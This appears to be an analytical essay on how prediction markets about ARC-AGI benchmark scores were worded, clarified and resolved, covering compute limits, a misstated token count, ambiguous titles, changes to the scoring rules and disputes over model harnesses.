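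The creator, evidently a user called Tossup, allowed any model that turns one sequence into another, as long as it did "no substantial post-hoc computation (like tree search)". A tree search explores many branching lines of reasoning and keeps the promising ones. Ordinary sampling and prompting were allowed. The creator first required a "single forward pass", or one run through the network, but dropped this after a trader pointed out that a model would need a separate pass for every pixel of its answer. When asked, the creator also allowed chain-of-thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The model had to produce its answers in a standard way, but the creator allowed any training method, however advanced, because outsiders know too little about how the big companies train their models.

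Much of what was new about o3 passes this test. Its long written reasoning is chain-of-thought, and OpenAI could train the model however it liked. A single attempt by o3 is clearly the work of an LLM if Nathan Lambert was right that o3 was one language model producing text in the ordinary way, but probably isn't if Chollet was right in guessing that o3 used a guided search.

The 1,024 attempts per puzzle are harder to classify. Each is ordinary sampling, but generating that many and returning the most common answer takes a lot of extra computing. With six samples, o3 looked much more like a standard LLM and scored 75.7%. Increasing the number to 1,024 took the score past 85%, but was also the step most likely to break the rule. It seems fair to call 1,024 attempts "substantial", though the creator had discretion to decide otherwise.

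For doubtful cases, the creator planned to ask whether the system belonged to the class of models that sceptics such as Chollet meant when they said LLMs could not solve ARC. This test also counts against o3. Before OpenAI announced o3, ARC Prize (2024) relayed the company's description of o1, o3's predecessor, as an entirely new paradigm and not just another LLM. OpenAI had an obvious interest in describing its product that way. But the tie-breaker depends more on how sceptics saw the category than on the engineering, and the organisers already treated reasoning models as something different.

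Traders put the chance of an LLM winning at 55% in March 2025 and 40% in May. Chen's award in December 2026 means the market's creator now has to decide whether an LLM won, and no decision has been recorded yet. Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source, so nobody has to guess how the system works, as they did with o3.

The difficulty may be with the definition of an LLM. Faisal credits the year's progress partly to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each puzzle while solving it. In one form of this, test-time training, the model updates its own parameters during the test. In the comments on Pfau's market, a trader had already quoted a paper that used this method to reach 53% on the public puzzles with a fairly small language model. Tossup's rule permits any kind of training and restricts only what happens when the model answers, but test-time training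 takes place while the model is answering. If Chen's system works this way, it is unclear from the written criteria whether it is an LLM.

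## Whether markets written after o3 avoided the same disputes

The o3 episode showed that a genuine ARC score could fail to count because it had cost too much or came from the wrong puzzles. Six Manifold markets written after December 2024 avoided some of these problems but ran into others. In all six, somebody clarified or changed something after trading had begun.

### One million tokens per question

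On Manifold, a user called JaundicedBaboon asked whether a model would match o3 with less computing. The market, *Before 2028, will any AI model achieve the same or greater benchmarks*, required one model to match or exceed three results from the o3 announcement: 87.5% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set, a rating of 2727 on the competitive programming site Codeforces, and 25.2% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The model could use an average of at most one million reasoning tokens per question.

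These criteria were fairly careful. They specified the puzzle set and a numerical computing limit. JaundicedBaboon also promised to keep the targets fixed if the final version of o3 did better or worse, which was sensible given how much lower the released o3 scored on ARC.

But the description also put o3's usage at 5.7 billion tokens "per task", which is 100 times too high. In the organisers' table, 5.7 billion is the total for all 100 puzzles, so o3 used about 57 million tokens on each. JaundicedBaboon made the same mistake with the cheaper run, listing 33 million tokens per task when the real figure was about 335,000.

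The market's conditions were therefore much easier to meet than they looked. A trader who trusted the description would have thought a model had to use 5,700 times fewer tokens than o3, but the real factor was 57. The cheaper o3 run was already well within the token limit and only 12 percentage points short of the ARC target.

JaundicedBaboon later noticed that the huge token count came from asking o3 the same question 1,024 times and taking the consensus. A single attempt used only about 56,000 tokens, so if "per question" meant per attempt, a limit of one million excluded almost nothing. JaundicedBaboon asked whether to cancel the market, and a trader called Bayesian voted for YES. The creator agreed, writing that anything else "would feel unfair to the holders" and that, strictly speaking, the event in the question had happened.

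JaundicedBaboon then had second thoughts, because the released o3 had done slightly worse than announced on some of the benchmarks and perhaps no model had achieved those scores yet. The market still resolved YES on 27 December. The year was evidently 2025, because the comments mention the released o3's results.

The creator didn't name the model that had met the criteria. It can't have been o3 if all the attempts count, because the 87.5% score took 57 million tokens per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro is a better candidate, since it had scored 90.5% earlier that month at $11.64 per puzzle. That would buy about 830,000 tokens even at the price of the standard GPT-5.2, and the Pro version presumably costs more per token, so it probably met the ARC condition. But nobody in the thread cited Codeforces or FrontierMath scores with token counts. One trader who bought YES at 88% was "about 99.5% confident"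 that models had the ability, but less sure that anyone would run the tests and report the tokens.

The fairness argument leaves out the traders who held NO shares. They lost what they had bet, and anyone who had relied on the 5.7 billion figure had a decent case for a refund. Resolving the market YES still seems slightly better than cancelling it, because the mistake was in a background paragraph, the million-token limit was explicit, and the description linked to the correct table. The stakes were also small, with ten traders and a top profit of Ṁ285.

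### What "top score" meant

Bayesian evidently wrote Manifold's market on whether a score on ARC-AGI-2 would reach 50% in 2025. In July 2025 the market was still titled *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?*, which sounds as if it refers to the best score by anyone. But the description tied the outcome to the $75,000 Top Score Prize, which only contest entries could win.

The trader bens noticed the mismatch but had bet NO assuming the looser meaning, so the stricter one only made that bet safer. In an online discussion that July, another bettor argued that forecasters underestimate how quickly AI masters a benchmark once it scores above 10%, and named ARC-AGI-2 as the obvious place to win some mana. The price of the market, apparently this one, then did not move when xAI released Grok 4, so the bettor read the contest rules, found that no commercial model could count, and sold. The bettor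 called the episode "kind of embarrassing" and had wanted to bet on the public leaderboard, but could not find a market on it.

The confusion continued after the clarification. When someone posted news about GPT-5 in the comments, the trader Usaar33 asked what commercial models had to do with the market. Another trader admitted losing mana because a linked market had climbed above 50% in anticipation of GPT-5, which then disappointed.

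At some point after July, the Manifold market's title changed to *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*. The market resolved NO on 5 December, when the winning entry had scored 24%. ARC Prize's best verified score for a commercial model that day was 37.6%, by Claude Opus 4.5, with systems built on top of commercial models listed separately. GPT-5.2 came out six days later, and one trader asked whether the market could be reopened for it. The looser reading might therefore well have produced a YES before the end of the year, and the people who lost were those who had bought YES because of the title.

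The description was clear enough for NO to be the right answer, but the creator could have prevented the problem by putting "prize-winning" in the title. A related Manifold market, *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, included a rule for scores exactly on the border between two ranges, but its title was still ambiguous.

### Whether the old cost cap carried over

Timothy Johnson's Manifold market, *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark*, was the closest to a bet on whether the organisers could recover from o3. It would resolve YES if they announced a new benchmark before the end of 2025 and the best AI result published in the following three months was less than half of the human-level target.

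Johnson decided how to treat cost only after a trader asked what would happen if a system reached that halfway mark by spending more than the organisers' $10,000 cap. He chose to ignore cost, because the point was to compare the new benchmark with o3's performance on the old one, and o3 had been expensive too. (He thought it had cost up to $1,000 per puzzle, which was too low.) Ryan Greenblatt had made the opposite choice, which was also reasonable, and Manifold traders had seen it lead to a NO despite a 91.5% score.

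The ruling could have hurt people holding YES, because it gave AI companies an extra way to reach the halfway mark. It probably didn't matter in practice, because the released o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025, a month after the organisers announced the benchmark.

"Human-level target" was the vaguer term, but nobody asked about it in the surviving comments. The average tester scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, the Grand Prize required 85%, and every puzzle had been solved by at least two people, which the organisers treat as 100%. Half of the target could be 30%, 42.5% or 50%. AI scores were so low that the market would resolve YES under any of these readings, but there is no record of how it resolved.

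### When the organisers changed the scoring

ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs to finish a game compared with a human baseline, and needing more actions lowers it.

Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, written by the user EchoNolan, counted only scores from the organisers' verified leaderboard. Traders therefore didn't have to argue, as they had over o3, about which puzzle set counted or whether to believe a company's own figures.

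Then, in April 2026, the organisers changed the baseline for each level from the second-best human player to the median player, and raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one game, an unlucky early choice could make the second-best player's action count impossible to match. The 100% cap also meant that very good results on most levels could not make up for a poor one. Under the old rules, one trader reported finishing a game in 469 actions against a baseline total of 577 and scoring only 76.6%.

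EchoNolan, the market's creator, was "pretty annoyed" because people had traded on the original meaning of the leaderboard. EchoNolan would have preferred to keep the old scoring, but the organisers do not publish results for the hidden games, so outsiders could not calculate what a model would have scored under the old rules. EchoNolan therefore adopted the new ones. This slightly hurt anyone who had bet on a later date, but the organisers put the average effect at half a percentage point, which is unlikely to matter for a 50% threshold.

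The scoring change mattered more for Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, where a model had to score at or above the human baseline "as evaluated by the creators of the benchmark". A model originally had to match the second-best person on every level. After the change, it had to match the median, and a very good level could offset a bad one. The trader PlasmaPower sold Ṁ770 of NO shares because the rules had changed, but still thought NO was likely.

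### Whether a model's software counts

The user eapache asked a related question in Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, using the same leaderboard. An AI model plays these games through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. The term "lab" left it unclear who should get the credit if an outsider built a clever harness around another company's model.

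The question came up because a blog post had reported about 80% on the public games for Claude Opus 4.6 in a fairly simple harness. The result was unverified, so it could not settle the market. But eapache worried that accepting such systems would make the market about which lab first submitted a harness built for this benchmark. The creator leaned towards counting only "plain" language models, and admitted having argued against that same interpretation in an earlier market.

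One trader objected that scaffolding, another word for this software, was impossible to define objectively. Another wanted to resolve the market using the leaderboard and credit whichever lab had made the underlying model. A third suggestion was to ban outside harnesses explicitly, since the issue would probably never arise.

Good evidence supports eapache's worry. The Decoder reported a test with Duke University in which Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. By July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed outside systems that scored 85.1% and 99.0% on the public games, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Such scores may reflect how well somebody prepared for those particular games.

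Every model runs in some harness, so a rule that counts only plain models has to define which setup is plain. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI complained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but these were general settings that it also used in its own products.

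The organisers eventually reported both kinds of score. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" that uses the company's own memory features. No earlier verified score above 50% is on record, so Astra's result should settle both 50% markets, but the latest archived copies of the market pages predate it.

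| Market | Last archived prices | Standard harness only | Provider Adapter allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model to reach 50% | June 2026: 52% for "before January 1 2027" | September 2026 | September 2026 |
| First lab to reach 50% | May 2026: OpenAI 32%, Anthropic 26%, Google 23%, other 18% | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Human baseline in 2026 | May 2026: 16% | NO so far | Probably YES |

Astra's score was high enough that eapache never needed to define a plain model. At medium reasoning effort, though, Astra scored 38.6% with one harness and 98.4% with the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. If the organisers had verified a system like that first, eapache would have had to choose between Anthropic and "Other".

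The human-baseline market could still face the same kind of dispute. The organisers wrote that Astra had surpassed the human baseline in action efficiency, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But they define the baseline as a score of 100%, and Astra scored 99.9%. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with the Provider Adapter, as Faisal reported in December 2026. A trader holding NO can still argue that only the Standard harness gives every model the same conditions. The market's text doesn't settle this, but it defers to the benchmark's creators, who have accepted both kinds of result.

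### An official leaderboard or a complete set of rules

When a market resolves from a leaderboard, traders know that somebody will run the test. JaundicedBaboon's market specified exact numbers, but no organisation had promised to measure all three scores and the tokens in the form the market required.

The drawback is that the people who run the leaderboard can unintentionally change the question. ARC Prize's June 2026 leaderboard notes did not mention the two harnesses, but the September notes did. April's half-point scoring change was much smaller than the 37-point gap between Astra's two best results. Traders had some warning, since ARC Prize's testing policy lets the organisers change their selection criteria at any time.

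The organisers' cost rule could have revived the original o3 dispute. Their policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000, and the September notes from ARC Prize still limited the leaderboard to systems that cost less than that. Every semi-private Astra run they reported cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. In 2025 the same limit had kept o3's 87.5% off the chart, but this time the organisers promised to list both kinds of result. A trader who had bet on a later date could complain that Astra broke the leaderboard's rules, but EchoNolan had agreed only to follow what the leaderboard showed.

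Writing every condition into the text protects traders from such changes only if the necessary data exist. Greenblatt's cost limit worked because the organisers published a cost for each o3 run. EchoNolan could not have enforced the original ARC-AGI-3 scoring even if the text had defined it carefully. Longer criteria also leave more room for mistakes, and some people will bet after reading only the title.

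The leaderboard is the better basis for most questions about a benchmark score, provided the creator adds a sentence or two about which result counts and what happens if the organisers change something. The January 2027 Grand Prize market on Manifold had a clause for future changes, but the clause conflicted with another of the market's rules. Without foreseeing the Provider Adapter, EchoNolan could have written that the highest verified score counts, under any harness and at any cost, using the scoring in force on the day.
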